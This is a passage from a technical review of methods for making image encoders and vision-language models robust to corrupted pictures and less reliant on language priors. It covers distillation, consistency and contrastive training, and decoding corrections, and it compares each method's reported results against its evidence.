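Even multiplying the attention term by 50 may not be enough. The paper describes the attention weights as already adding up to 1, but its formula applies a softmax to them again, which makes them nearly equal. If a head in the teacher gives all its weight to one patch and the same head in the student gives all its weight to another, the divergence is only about 0.0016, or 0.08 after multiplying by 50. If the code follows the printed formula, the attention term could have had only a little influence.

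The researchers trained a separate student for each corruption on ImageNet-100, without labels, for 25 epochs. They then fine-tuned each student with labels on images with the same corruption and tested it on that corruption. Their supervised baseline starts from the same DINO encoder but skips the label-free step. The table gives accuracy on the 5,000 validation images.

| Corruption | Contrastive Inversion (%) | Supervised baseline (%) | Distilled student (%) |
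|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of pixels masked | 86.27 | 82.90 | 85.41 |
| 90% of pixels masked | 83.92 | 78.26 | 81.94 |
| Noise 0.3 | 83.04 | 87.48 | 88.77 |
| Noise 0.5 | 77.49 | 82.56 | 84.64 |
| Moderate blur | 84.72 | 87.46 | 89.11 |
| Strong blur | 78.68 | 80.08 | 83.94 |

The supervised baseline is the fairer comparison because both networks started from the same weights and used the same labels. The distilled student beat it in all six settings, by 1.3 to 3.9 points, with a larger lead at the higher severity of each corruption. Some of this lead could come from the student's 25 extra epochs on corrupted images, since the baseline had no equivalent stage.

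Contrastive Inversion did better on masked images and worse on noisy and blurred ones, but this doesn't show which loss is better. Its encoder was a CLIP ResNet-101, so the architecture, pretraining data and loss all differed. Alexis and colleagues suggest that DINO's features make better targets than CLIP's. To test this, they would have to train both encoders with the same loss.

The ablation does compare losses on one encoder:

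| Parts that the student matches | 90% masked (%) | Noise 0.5 (%) | Strong blur (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised baseline) | 78.26 | 82.56 | 80.08 |
| Class token | 81.21 | 84.05 | 83.56 |
| Class token and patch tokens | 81.85 | 84.44 | 83.74 |
| Class token and attention maps | 81.39 | 83.93 | 83.82 |
| All three | 81.94 | 84.64 | 83.94 |

The class token alone provided between 72% and 90% of the gain over the baseline, and the patch tokens added 0.2 to 0.6 points. Adding attention maps to the class token slightly lowered accuracy under noise, while adding them to both kinds of token raised it by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Because the test used only 5,000 images, the choice of images gives each figure a margin of error of about one point. The error ranges that Alexis and colleagues report measure variation across random draws of the corruption, not across training runs, so it is unclear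 whether the smaller gains would recur if the model were retrained.

Matching the class token is therefore a sensible first version for classification. The patch tokens could matter more for tasks that depend on location, such as outlining objects, but these experiments tested only classification.

### Transfer to other kinds of image

Alexis and colleagues also fine-tuned students that had learned from ImageNet-100 on labelled images from STL-10 (photographs in ten classes), RESISC45 (aerial views) and CAMELYON17 (microscope images of tissue that may include a tumour). They again used the same corruption in training and testing.

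| Collection and corruption | Contrastive Inversion (%) | Supervised baseline (%) | Distilled student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, 90% masked | 86.90 | 69.51 | 90.99 |
| STL-10, noise 0.5 | 78.58 | 79.95 | 92.11 |
| STL-10, strong blur | 80.17 | 86.22 | 90.35 |
| CAMELYON17, 90% masked | 55.84 | 56.20 | 76.03 |
| CAMELYON17, noise 0.5 | 62.27 | 55.86 | 65.24 |
| CAMELYON17, strong blur | 73.88 | 59.73 | 74.77 |
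| RESISC45, strong blur | 74.60 | 84.68 | 86.03 |
| CIFAR-10, strong blur | 92.21 | 95.91 | 97.02 |
| CIFAR-100, strong blur | 63.55 | 80.56 | 82.19 |

The gain over the supervised baseline is large on STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images. Under blur it is 4.1 points, compared with 1.1 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000. This fits another experiment, which varied the share of ImageNet-100 labels used for fine-tuning from 0.5% to 100%. The student's lead was largest with the fewest labels, and with 5% to 10% of the labels its accuracy approached that of a model trained on all of them. A student that can already handle the corruption seems to need fewer labelled examples to learn the classes.

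CAMELYON17 doesn't fit this explanation, since it has over 450,000 images and the gaps are still large. The baseline scored between 56% and 60% there, not much better than guessing between the two possible answers, so part of the gap may reflect a failure of the baseline.

Ravula and colleagues' earlier transfer tests of Contrastive Inversion had more mixed results. On chest X-rays, their student model beat their supervised baseline when pixels were masked (84.0% to 82.1%) but lost to it when noise was added (79.7% to 83.5%).

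### What the method needs in practice

The teacher needs a clean image for every training pair, although Alexis and colleagues present their method as useful where clean images are scarce or unavailable. A hospital with only noisy scans can't create those pairs from its own data. It could train a student on ordinary photographs with similar noise added and then fine-tune it on labelled scans, as in the transfer tests, but the added noise would have to closely match the noise in its scans.

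The need for a separate encoder for each corruption is harder to work around. A program that receives a mix of blurred, noisy and masked images would have to identify the damage in each one before choosing an encoder, and no encoder would match an image with two kinds of damage. Alexis and colleagues name mixed and unknown corruptions as an open problem. They tested the student on more severe versions of the training corruption, where it kept its advantage, but not on other types of corruption.

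Their tests also leave out clean images. A student trained only on heavy noise may have become worse at processing them, which matters if the same encoder has to handle both noisy and clean images. A team can check this without labels by comparing the student's embeddings of a few thousand clean images with the teacher's.

### Why close embeddings give the same answers

Fine-tuning with labels adapts a classifier to whatever embeddings the student produces, but zero-shot classification trains no classifier. Instead, CLIP's text encoder embeds a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a fox", and the predicted class is the one whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding. The text embeddings stay fixed, so a retrained image encoder has to keep its embeddings close to the original ones.

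Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, prove how close is close enough. Their method, FARE, trains CLIP to resist adversarial changes, which an attacker designs to cause errors, but the theorem doesn't depend on that purpose. If $u$ is the original embedding, $v$ the new one and $t$ the text embedding, then

$$\big|\cos(v,t)-\cos(u,t)\big|\le\frac{2\,\lVert v-u\rVert}{\max(\lVert u\rVert,\lVert v\rVert)}.$$

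The proof has three steps:

1. Scale all three embeddings to length 1. Each cosine is then an inner product with the same text embedding, so the two cosines differ by at most the distance between the scaled versions of $u$ and $v$.
2. Split that distance into the effect of moving from $u$ to $v$ and the effect of their different lengths. Each is at most $\lVert v-u\rVert/\lVert u\rVert$, because the lengths of two vectors can't differ by more than the distance between them. Together they are at most $2\lVert v-u\rVert/\lVert u\rVert$.
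3. Swap the roles of $u$ and $v$ to get the same bound with $\lVert v\rVert$ in place of $\lVert u\rVert$, and take the smaller of the two.

For example, if the embedding has length 10 and moves by 0.2, no similarity can change by more than 0.04. In the worst case, the leading class loses 0.04 and another class gains 0.04, so the answer can't change if the leading class was ahead by more than 0.08. When the lead is smaller, the theorem gives no guarantee, although the answer may well stay the same.

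Schlarmann and colleagues state the theorem for one image and two encoders, but the proof works for any two embeddings. It therefore also applies when $u$ is the teacher's embedding of the clean view and $v$ is the student's embedding of the corrupted view. If the squared error on an image is small enough, the student's zero-shot prediction for the corrupted view will match the teacher's for the clean view. This guarantee applies to each image separately, so the average loss can be low even when the embeddings of a few images have moved a long way.

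Similarly, a linear classifier's score for a class with weights $w$ changes by at most $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v-u\rVert$ when the embedding changes from $u$ to $v$. This explains why a classifier for the teacher's clean embeddings could also work on embeddings from Ravula and colleagues' student models.

### Measuring the effect of everyday edits

The corruptions so far were severe enough that Ravula and colleagues expected most people to fail on some of the images. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests four encoders from the CLIP family and two from the DINOv2 family on nine types of milder change, such as JPEG compression at qualities between 30 and 70.

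For each image and type of change, they embed the original and several altered copies, scale each embedding to length 1, and measure how far apart the results are in three ways:

- The cosine measure is $(1-c)/2$, where $c$ is the lowest cosine similarity between any two of the embeddings.
- The Euclidean measure is half the largest distance between any two, which equals the square root of the cosine measure.
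- The DivergenceRadius is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings.

All three measures range from 0, when the embeddings are identical, to 1, and none needs labels. Liu and colleagues favour the DivergenceRadius because it reaches 1 whenever the embeddings are spread evenly around the origin. For example, three embeddings at 120 degrees to one another have a radius of 1 but a cosine measure of 0.75. Such extreme cases did not occur in their tests, and the radius equals the Euclidean measure for two embeddings, so the choice matters little for ordinary corruptions.

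Under JPEG compression, the average radius on ImageNet was 0.084 for a large CLIP transformer and 0.038 for a DINOv2 transformer of the same size. Under defocus blur, CLIP had the smaller radius, at 0.108 compared with 0.146 for DINOv2. No encoder had the smallest radius for every type of change, although CLIP's transformers consistently had smaller radii than its ResNets of similar size. The largest DINOv2 encoder was more stable than the smaller one, but larger CLIP encoders were generally less stable than smaller ones.

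Mild changes still reduced accuracy. The large CLIP transformer's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 68.4% on the original images, 65.1% after JPEG compression, 60.1% after defocus blur and 59.0% after glass blur. Across the nine types, the correlation between the average radius and the drop in accuracy was 0.92, although defocus blur gave CLIP the largest radius and glass blur reduced its accuracy the most. A team without labels can use the radius to find the corruptions that deserve attention, but it needs labelled images to convert a radius into an expected accuracy.

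### Balancing stability against clean accuracy

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the large CLIP transformer on 20,000 unlabelled ImageNet images with JPEG compression. Their loss for each image is

$$-\cos\big(f'(x),\,f'(T(x))\big)-\lambda\cos\big(f(x),\,f'(x)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the original encoder, $f'$ is the new encoder being trained, and $T(x)$ is the compressed copy. The first term brings the new encoder's embeddings of $x$ and $T(x)$ together. The second term keeps the new encoder close to the original, as described earlier, with $\lambda$ in place of $\mu$, but this formula has no stop-gradient.

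| Encoder | DivergenceRadius under JPEG | Zero-shot accuracy on clean images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.084 | 68.38 |
| $\lambda=0$ | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.05 | 66.61 |
| $\lambda=1$ (default) | 0.06 | 67.99 |
| $\lambda=5$ | 0.07 | 68.31 |

Without the second term, the encoder had by far the best stability score, but its accuracy was close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The encoder may have collapsed. Alternatively, training could have moved all the new embeddings away from the text embeddings while keeping different images apart, because the first term depends only on how the new embeddings relate to one another. A linear classifier trained on the new embeddings would distinguish the two cases, since it would fail after a collapse but could still work if the embeddings had only moved.

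With $\lambda=1$, fine-tuning reduced the radius by about 29% and clean accuracy by 0.4 points. The results after fine-tuning don't include accuracy on compressed images, which is needed to judge whether this trade-off is worthwhile. If the accuracy lost to compression shrinks in proportion to the radius, the loss would fall from 3.3 points to about 2.4, and accuracy on compressed images would rise from 65.1% to about 65.6%. This estimate is rough and could easily be wrong, but a gain of half a point would be small for 50 epochs of training. The results therefore show that fine-tuning makes the embeddings more stable, but not that it makes answers on compressed images more accurate.

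Using the frozen encoder for both targets would make $\lambda$ less risky, because a general shift away from the text embeddings would raise the loss even at $\lambda=0$. $\lambda$ would control only how much the training emphasises clean images over corrupted ones. This version follows directly from the design of Alexis and colleagues, but it would need to be compared separately with the loss of Liu and colleagues.

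It is also possible to set a limit on the change in clean embeddings and let the program find the weight. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, do this for adversarial training. They require

$$\lVert f'(x)-f(x)\rVert^2\le\rho\,\lVert f(x)\rVert^2,$$

and a small second network raises the weight for images that exceed the limit and lowers it for the others. The setting $\rho$ is easier to interpret than $\lambda$, because it is the largest squared change allowed relative to the squared length of the original embedding. Putting it into the theorem above shows that no cosine similarity can change by more than $2\sqrt\rho$. At $\rho=0.1$, a value they use, the bound is 0.63, which is too loose to guarantee many answers. Any benefit at that setting has to come from experiments.

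In those experiments, limiting the change did help. The original CLIP encoder, a smaller transformer than the one above, had a zero-shot accuracy of 59.8% on clean ImageNet images. After adversarial training at the same strength, accuracy was 52.9% with FARE and 55.7% with the limit. Khodabandeh and colleagues also tested both versions on ImageNet-C, whose corruptions neither had trained on. FARE was substantially less accurate than the original encoder. The version with the limit was much more accurate than FARE and beat the original on JPEG compression. Resistance to an attacker's tiny changes does not guarantee resistance to blur or fog, so a team concerned about ordinary corruptions should train and test on those directly.

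## Training a vision-language model on its own clean-image answers

A vision-language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the picture, the question and the tokens already written, so a consistency loss for such a model compares two sets of token probabilities at every position in the answer. NOPD does this with one model as both teacher and student, and its loss does not use the correct answers.

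### One step of NOPD

1. The program takes a question $q$ and its picture $x$ and makes a corrupted copy $T(x)$, using noise, lower resolution or a gamma transformation, which mostly lightens or darkens the mid-tones.
2. The model writes an answer $y$ from the question and the corrupted picture, up to a limit of 2,048 tokens.
3. The same model processes the question, the clean picture and the answer from step 2. It writes nothing new. At each position, it only computes how likely every possible next token is, given the tokens before it.
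4. The program computes the reverse KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities at each position and adds up the results.
5. It updates the model to bring the corrupted-view probabilities closer to the clean-view ones, which a stop-gradient holds fixed.

With $\pi_\theta$ for the model's probabilities and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, the loss is

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,T(x),y_{<t})\ \Big\|\ \mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,x,y_{<t})\big]\Big).$$

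Suppose the question is about a triangle with a side labelled 8, and the answer so far reads "The side has length". These probabilities for the next token are invented:

| Next token | Corrupted picture | Clean picture | Push on the raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.54 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.90 | +0.63 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.09 |

The divergence at this position is about 0.75. Where the next token is an equals sign whatever the picture shows, the two columns nearly match and the divergence is close to zero. Most of the training signal therefore comes from tokens that depend on the picture.

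The model writes its own answer in step 2, so training covers the mistakes it makes on corrupted pictures. But if it misreads a length and writes "The side has length 6", the teacher's input also contains that sentence, and the teacher may go on calculating with 6 despite having the clean picture. The most useful correction is then at the token where the misreading happens. This fits with the paper's decision to limit answer length because early errors carry over into everything after them. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens brought little extra benefit.

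### Why an uncorrupted picture teaches nothing

The gradient of the loss is

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\hat y_t}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(\hat y_t\mid q,T(x),y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(\hat y_t\mid q,x,y_{<t})}\ \nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(\hat y_t\mid q,T(x),y_{<t})\right],$$

where $\hat y_t$ is a token drawn from the corrupted-view probabilities. The logarithm acts as a weight. It is positive for a token that is more likely with the corrupted picture than with the clean one, and training tends to make such a token less likely.

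If $T(x)=x$, the two probabilities are equal, and the weight is $\ln 1=0$ for every token. The gradient is then zero whether the answer is right or wrong. A frozen teacher wouldn't help, because the student starts as an exact copy of it and its parameters would never change.

In the experiments, NOPD improved accuracy more with corrupted images than without them. Before NOPD training, Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, scored 73.2% on the test questions of Geometry3K, a collection of geometry problems with diagrams. NOPD without corruption raised the score only to 73.6%, while NOPD with noise alone raised it to 77.1%. The other two corruptions, each used alone, gave 74.4% and 76.8%, and all three together gave 78.0%.

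More varied answers are unlikely to explain why corruption helped. The NOPD researchers sampled answers at different temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses tokens, and had a language model rate how varied the answers were. At a temperature of 1.0, variety was rated 7.4 out of 10 both with and without corruption, yet accuracy differed by 4.4 points.

The teacher needs information the student lacks, but this need not be a better image. In OPSD, an earlier method, the teacher gets the written solution to the problem. OPSD scored 76.4% on the same test, and combining it with NOPD gave 78.5%, only half a point above NOPD alone. Using NOPD alone, without written solutions, therefore seems to lose little on this test.

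### Results on ordinary pictures

The first experiments trained on about 2,100 Geometry3K problems for 100 steps. The model wrote 32 answers per step, or about 3,200 in total, so it saw each problem once or twice. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 33.7% to 53.7% on the Geometry3K validation problems and from 68.4% to 75.8% on MathVista. The Geometry3K validation problems come from the same collection as the training problems, so the 7.4-point gain on MathVista is better evidence of a general improvement.

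A larger experiment used 54,000 reasoning questions, 56,000 chart questions and 19,000 general questions from ten collections, and added 1,000 training steps. Each cell of the table lists the untrained model's accuracy first.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (%) | GLM-4.6V-Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision (mathematics) | 22.4 → 34.4 | 59.6 → 62.1 | 54.1 → 57.5 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 68.6 → 78.4 | 78.5 → 81.4 | 82.9 → 83.3 |
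| CharXiv (charts) | 42.5 → 47.5 | 53.0 → 58.4 | 59.6 → 63.5 |
| ChartQA-Pro (charts) | 43.3 → 44.3 | 58.4 → 62.9 | 62.6 → 62.4 |
| BLINK (visual perception) | 56.4 → 62.3 | 64.7 → 64.1 | 65.5 → 66.4 |
| MMBench-EN (general questions) | 83.4 → 83.6 | 90.6 → 90.4 | 91.0 → 90.8 |
| Average gain over all 12 benchmarks | 5.6 points | 2.3 points | 1.6 points |

The table includes every benchmark on which a score fell. These drops were between 0.2 and 0.6 points, small enough to be chance. The paper reports that GLM-4.6V-Flash improved on 10 of 12 benchmarks, but the score on one of these, Realworld-QA, stayed at 76.9%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained the most, but it started as the weakest of the three models, so its 20-point gain in geometry is a poor guide to how much a newer model would improve.

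To prepare this larger training set, the researchers used another model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, to remove questions that don't require the picture. That model didn't supply answers, so the loss used no outside supervision, although the full pipeline did. The filter could matter a lot, because when the model being trained can answer a question from its text alone, it gives nearly the same probabilities on the clean and corrupted views and learns little.

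### Why answers on clean pictures improve

NOPD raised accuracy on clean images, even though copying the clean answer can only remove errors caused by corruption. The comparison of teachers suggests how this happened. Before this training, Qwen3.5-2B scored 76.1% on MathVista.

| Teacher | MathVista (%) |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 76.9 |
| Averaged | 79.1 |
| Synchronised with the student | 80.4 |

With a frozen teacher, the gain was only 0.8 points, about what the earlier argument predicts. Most of the gain required a teacher that changes during training. Training on corrupted images may help the model read clean ones better, which then provides better targets for the next step. The NOPD paper suggests much the same. Despite the risk of collapse with a synchronised teacher, the larger run improved all three models.

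The gains may come partly from shorter reasoning as well as better reading of pictures. On MathVista, the trained Qwen3.5-2B used 57.9% fewer tokens per answer while its accuracy rose by 4.3 points. The model evidently changed how it reasons, and shorter reasoning leaves fewer chances for error. NOPD also improved picture descriptions, which don't require long calculations. After 200 steps on 50,000 images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on CaptionQA, which tests how useful a caption is for answering questions about the image, rose from 75.3% to 82.3%. This supports the idea that the model got better at extracting what a picture shows.

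### The missing test on corrupted pictures

All these benchmarks use ordinary pictures, and the NOPD paper doesn't report accuracy on corrupted ones, even in its appendix. The results therefore show that the model's general ability improved, but not whether it became more robust to corruption. Accuracy on noisy and low-resolution pictures probably improved, because the loss trains the model to answer better on corrupted pictures. But clean accuracy may have risen by as much or more, in which case the gap between the two would have stayed the same or grown.

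Two papers describe suitable tests. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) adds impulse, Gaussian and shot noise to images at severities 1 to 5 and measures the change from clean performance. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts the ImageNet-C approach to benchmarks for vision-language models. Running either test on a model before and after NOPD would settle the question.

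*EchoDistill* (2026) applies the same design to sound. It trains a student on noisy recordings with a frozen teacher that receives the clean versions, and its stated aim is to improve answers on noisy recordings without worsening those on clean ones. A frozen teacher suits that aim because its answers on clean recordings can't drift. NOPD's synchronised teacher seems better suited to improving answers on clean images. The best teacher on MathVista may therefore not be the best one for corrupted pictures.

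### Answers that come from language alone

Some methods do the opposite and push the model's final answer away from the one it gives when the image is too damaged to be useful. They treat that answer as a sample of the model's language prior, meaning the answer it would give from the wording of the question alone.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models* how strong these priors were in models of the time. They asked models about the colour, shape and number of 80 kinds of object while giving them pure noise, a black or white image, or no image. The models still gave specific answers, favouring "white" for colour, "round" for shape and "many" for number. When asked the colour of a fox that wasn't there, the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B confidently gave answers such as brown or grey.

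For questions with a fixed list of answers, Zhang and colleagues divide each answer's probability with the picture by its probability without it. If "yes" has probability 0.6 with the picture and 0.7 without, and "no" has 0.4 and 0.3, the ratios are 0.86 and 1.33, so the corrected answer is "no". A second softmax turns the ratios back into probabilities.

### Subtracting the language prior

For free text, they compute the raw scores $l$ with the picture and $l'$ without it, and choose the next token from

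$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,l-\alpha\,l'\big]\ \propto\ \frac{p^{\,1+\alpha}}{(p')^{\alpha}},$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the corresponding probabilities and $\alpha$, set to 1 in their experiments, controls the strength. They call this visual debias decoding, or VDD. It changes how the program picks tokens and requires no training. Here is an invented example for a photograph of a polar bear:

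| Colour | With the picture | Without it | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| White | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Black | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The picture made "white" eight times as likely, and the subtraction amplifies that change, but it can also amplify nonsense. A word with a probability of 0.001 with the picture and 0.0000001 without it would have $p^2/p'=10$, compared with 3.2 for "white". VDD therefore keeps only tokens whose probability with the picture is at least a tenth of the highest one, here 0.05.

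An earlier method, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), uses the same formula but with a heavily noised image instead of no image. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on parts of MME, a benchmark of perception and reasoning. Scores are in points, and higher is better.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | LLaVA-v1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 891 | 929 |
| VCD (noised picture) | 899 | 854 |
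| VDD (placeholder token instead of a picture) | 948 | 1,021 |

They attribute VCD's poor result on the larger model to its sensitivity to the amount of noise. VDD has no noise level to set because it withholds the picture entirely. But how it does so still matters, since removing the picture tokens instead of replacing them with a placeholder gave VDD only 893 points on the smaller model. Ordinary settings can matter as much as the correction. On POPE, a benchmark of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, lowering the sampling temperature alone raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 76 to about 84. A comparison of decoding methods is therefore informative only if the settings for each method are chosen with equal care.

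VDD lowered average accuracy on MMMU, a collection of college exam questions, from 35.7% to 34.3%. On some subjects, the models did as well or better with no picture. The language prior there includes real knowledge, and subtracting the prior penalizes answers based on that knowledge. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.6 with the picture and 0.7 without it, and a wrong answer has 0.4 and 0.3. Then $p^2/p'$ is 0.51 for the right answer and 0.53 for the wrong one, so VDD changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

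### Using several damaged pictures

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework*, extend the subtraction to several altered inputs. Their method, SCI, computes

$$p\ \propto\ \exp(\mathrm{TC}/\tau_1)\cdot\exp(\mathrm{VC}/\tau_2).$$

- $\mathrm{VC}$ is the raw score with the real picture minus the average score over one to three damaged ones. These are a black image and two heavily noised ones.
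- $\mathrm{TC}$ is the highest raw score each token gets across several versions of the prompt, such as one that adds an instruction to look at details.
- $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ set the weight of each part. A smaller value gives more weight.

They built a separate version of a test set called DRBench for each model. Its bias subset contains the questions where the model gives the same wrong answer with the real picture and with the damaged ones. Its sensitivity subset contains questions where rewording the prompt changes the model's answer. The next table uses the version of SCI with two damaged pictures and two extra prompts.

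| Test | LLaVA-NeXT (%) | With SCI (%) | Qwen2-VL (%) | With SCI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias subset | 0.0 | 26.1 | 6.1 | 25.1 |
| Both subsets together | 18.8 | 34.2 | 14.5 | 29.5 |
| All 13,251 questions | 70.5 | 70.8 | 80.6 | 81.0 |

The gains on the bias subset look large because Tang and colleagues chose only questions that LLaVA-NeXT had answered wrong, so changing an answer could not lower its score. On the subset's multiple-choice questions, even the largest version of SCI reached only 24.9% with LLaVA-NeXT and 27.0% with Qwen2-VL, and guessing would give about 25%.

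In the published results, SCI's gains on the two subsets appear to be mostly offset by losses on other questions. For LLaVA-NeXT, SCI answered about 505 more of the subsets' 3,270 questions correctly, but the net gain over all 13,251 questions was only about 44. If both results come from the same settings, SCI lost about 460 correct answers on the remaining questions. The same calculation for Qwen2-VL gives a gain of about 263 on the subsets and a loss of about 210 on the other questions.

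A fairer test applies SCI to questions selected for the other model. Qwen2-VL's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 62.8% on LLaVA-NeXT's subsets, and LLaVA-NeXT's rose from 32.9% to 36.6% on Qwen2-VL's. SCI therefore helps on questions where priors tend to mislead, but only by a few points. Nearly all the benefit comes from the damaged pictures. On Qwen2-VL's two subsets, the damaged pictures alone raised accuracy from 14.5% to 28.5%, while the extra prompts alone raised it to 15.0%. SCI took 1.8 times as long as ordinary inference when it processed the inputs together, and 5 times as long when it processed them one by one.

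### Training against the language prior

Subtraction has to run for every answer, whereas training can make the model less likely to give answers based on its priors. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, start from a collection that pairs each question with a preferred answer. They generate one kind of rejected answer by masking the whole picture and having the model answer the question. They generate a second kind by masking the question and leaving the picture, which produces irrelevant descriptions.

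The standard way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It computes a margin

$$m=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

where $x$ now stands for the question and picture together, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the original model and $\beta$ a constant. The loss is $-\ln\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$, and it falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer.

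The difficulty is that an answer given without the picture can be right by chance. A model that can't see the photograph will say a bear is brown, and most of the time it is. Training against that answer would then teach the model to avoid the truth. The proposed method, NaPO, reduces the damage with the loss

$$\frac{1-\sigma(m)^q}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1.$$

As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes the DPO loss. Differentiating both losses shows that NaPO multiplies the strength of each DPO update by $\sigma(m)^q$. If the model strongly favours the supposedly bad answer, with $\sigma(m)=0.1$, the gradient with respect to the margin has size 0.90 under DPO and 0.28 under NaPO with $q=0.5$. Such pairs are the most likely to be mislabelled, so NaPO learns less from them. During training, the program raises $q$ when the average margin in a batch is small. Zhang, Tang and colleagues based this rule on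 100 answers that they checked by hand, where the supposedly bad answers that were actually good tended to have smaller margins.

They measured the effect on VLind-Bench, which tests language priors and commonsense bias, and on Object HalBench, which counts responses that mention objects that aren't in the picture. The figures are for LLaVA-v1.5-7B.

| Training | Language-prior score | Commonsense score | Responses with absent objects (%) |
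|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.6 |
| DPO on the original pairs | 25.4 | 39.4 | 32.0 |
| NaPO with the new rejected answers, same amount of data | 40.9 | 51.3 | 28.3 |
| NaPO with the new rejected answers, all data | 44.0 | 58.9 | 25.7 |

The third row shows that most of the advantage over DPO remains when the amount of data is the same. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the gain over DPO was much smaller, from 21.2 to 25.1 on language priors. The contribution of the new loss is also less clear. With only the language-biased answers added, replacing NaPO with DPO lowered the language-prior score from 36.4 to 29.9 but raised the commonsense score from 40.4 to 44.7. The method needs preferred answers throughout. Here they come from the feedback of open-source models, so the method avoids human labels but still depends on other models.

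### Moving the clean answer away from the damaged one

Reinforcement learning allows a more direct version. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors of a model trained with rewards for correct answers and found that 67% came from misreading the picture. Their method, PAPO, keeps the reward and adds a term that increases the KL divergence between the model's output on the original picture and on a copy with, for example, 60% of its patches masked. *Perception Without Engagement* (2026) uses a similar term for video. Set beside NOPD's loss, with $\tilde x$ for the damaged input and the question and earlier tokens left out, it looks like this:

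$$\text{NOPD lowers } D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|T(x))\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)]\big),\qquad \text{the video method raises } D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot|\tilde x)]\big).$$

NOPD trains the model's answer on a damaged input, using its answer on the clean input as the target. The video method instead trains the model to move its answer on the clean input away from the one it gives when the input is damaged.

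PAPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over nine tests to 61.7%, compared with 58.8% for the same reinforcement learning without the extra term. About 60% of that gain came from one test of counting objects, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. Accuracy on one mathematics benchmark fell by 1.3 points. Because a KL divergence has no upper limit, a model can keep raising it without getting better at reading images, and training can collapse. Wang and colleagues add a penalty on the randomness of both outputs to prevent this.

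### How much evidence the damaged picture still holds

Consistency training assumes that the corrupted picture still contains what the model needs to answer, while contrastive methods assume that it doesn't. Applying either method when its assumption is false can make the model worse.

Suppose consistency training replaces every photograph with the same grey rectangle and trains the model to match its clean-image answers to "What colour is the bear?" The model can't tell the bears apart, so it can learn at most which colours are common, which is a language prior. If the corruption is instead light noise that leaves the bear perfectly visible, training the model to answer differently from how it answers on the noisy copy would deliberately teach it a corruption bias.

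The type of corruption doesn't determine whether a picture's content survives. Noise is the most effective single corruption in NOPD, which needs the content to survive, while SCI uses much heavier noise to remove it. Wang and colleagues chose masking for PAPO because they found that even heavy noise usually leaves a picture's meaning intact. PAPO worked best with 60% to 80% of the picture masked, and a completely black picture did worse. A plausible reason is that a model can easily learn to react to blackness without learning to read the content of normal pictures.

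Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *CPPO*, use both assumptions in one loss. For each answer, their program makes one copy of the picture that keeps the relevant content, for example with mild noise, and one that removes it, for example by masking regions. If $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the KL divergences between the original output and the outputs on these two copies, the loss for a token is

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{(D^+-D^-)/\tau}\big),$$

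where $\tau$ is a temperature. With $\tau=1$, it is 0.34 if $D^+=0.1$ and $D^-=1$, and 1.24 if the two are the other way round. The program applies the loss only to answers that earn an above-average reward for correctness, and only to the tokens whose probabilities become most spread out when the content disappears. In the triangle example, that would include the length of the side but probably not the equals sign. Over seven benchmarks, CPPO averaged 40.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 48.2% for a 7-billion one, compared with 37.8% and 46.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning. These gains are modest, and the method needs correct answers.

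To find out which assumption holds for a given corruption, a team can collect a few hundred questions with known answers and compare the model's scores with the clean picture, the corrupted picture and no picture. People should also answer from the corrupted pictures alone, because a model may fail to use evidence that is still in them.

| People, from the corrupted picture | Model, from the corrupted picture | What to do |
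|---|---|---|
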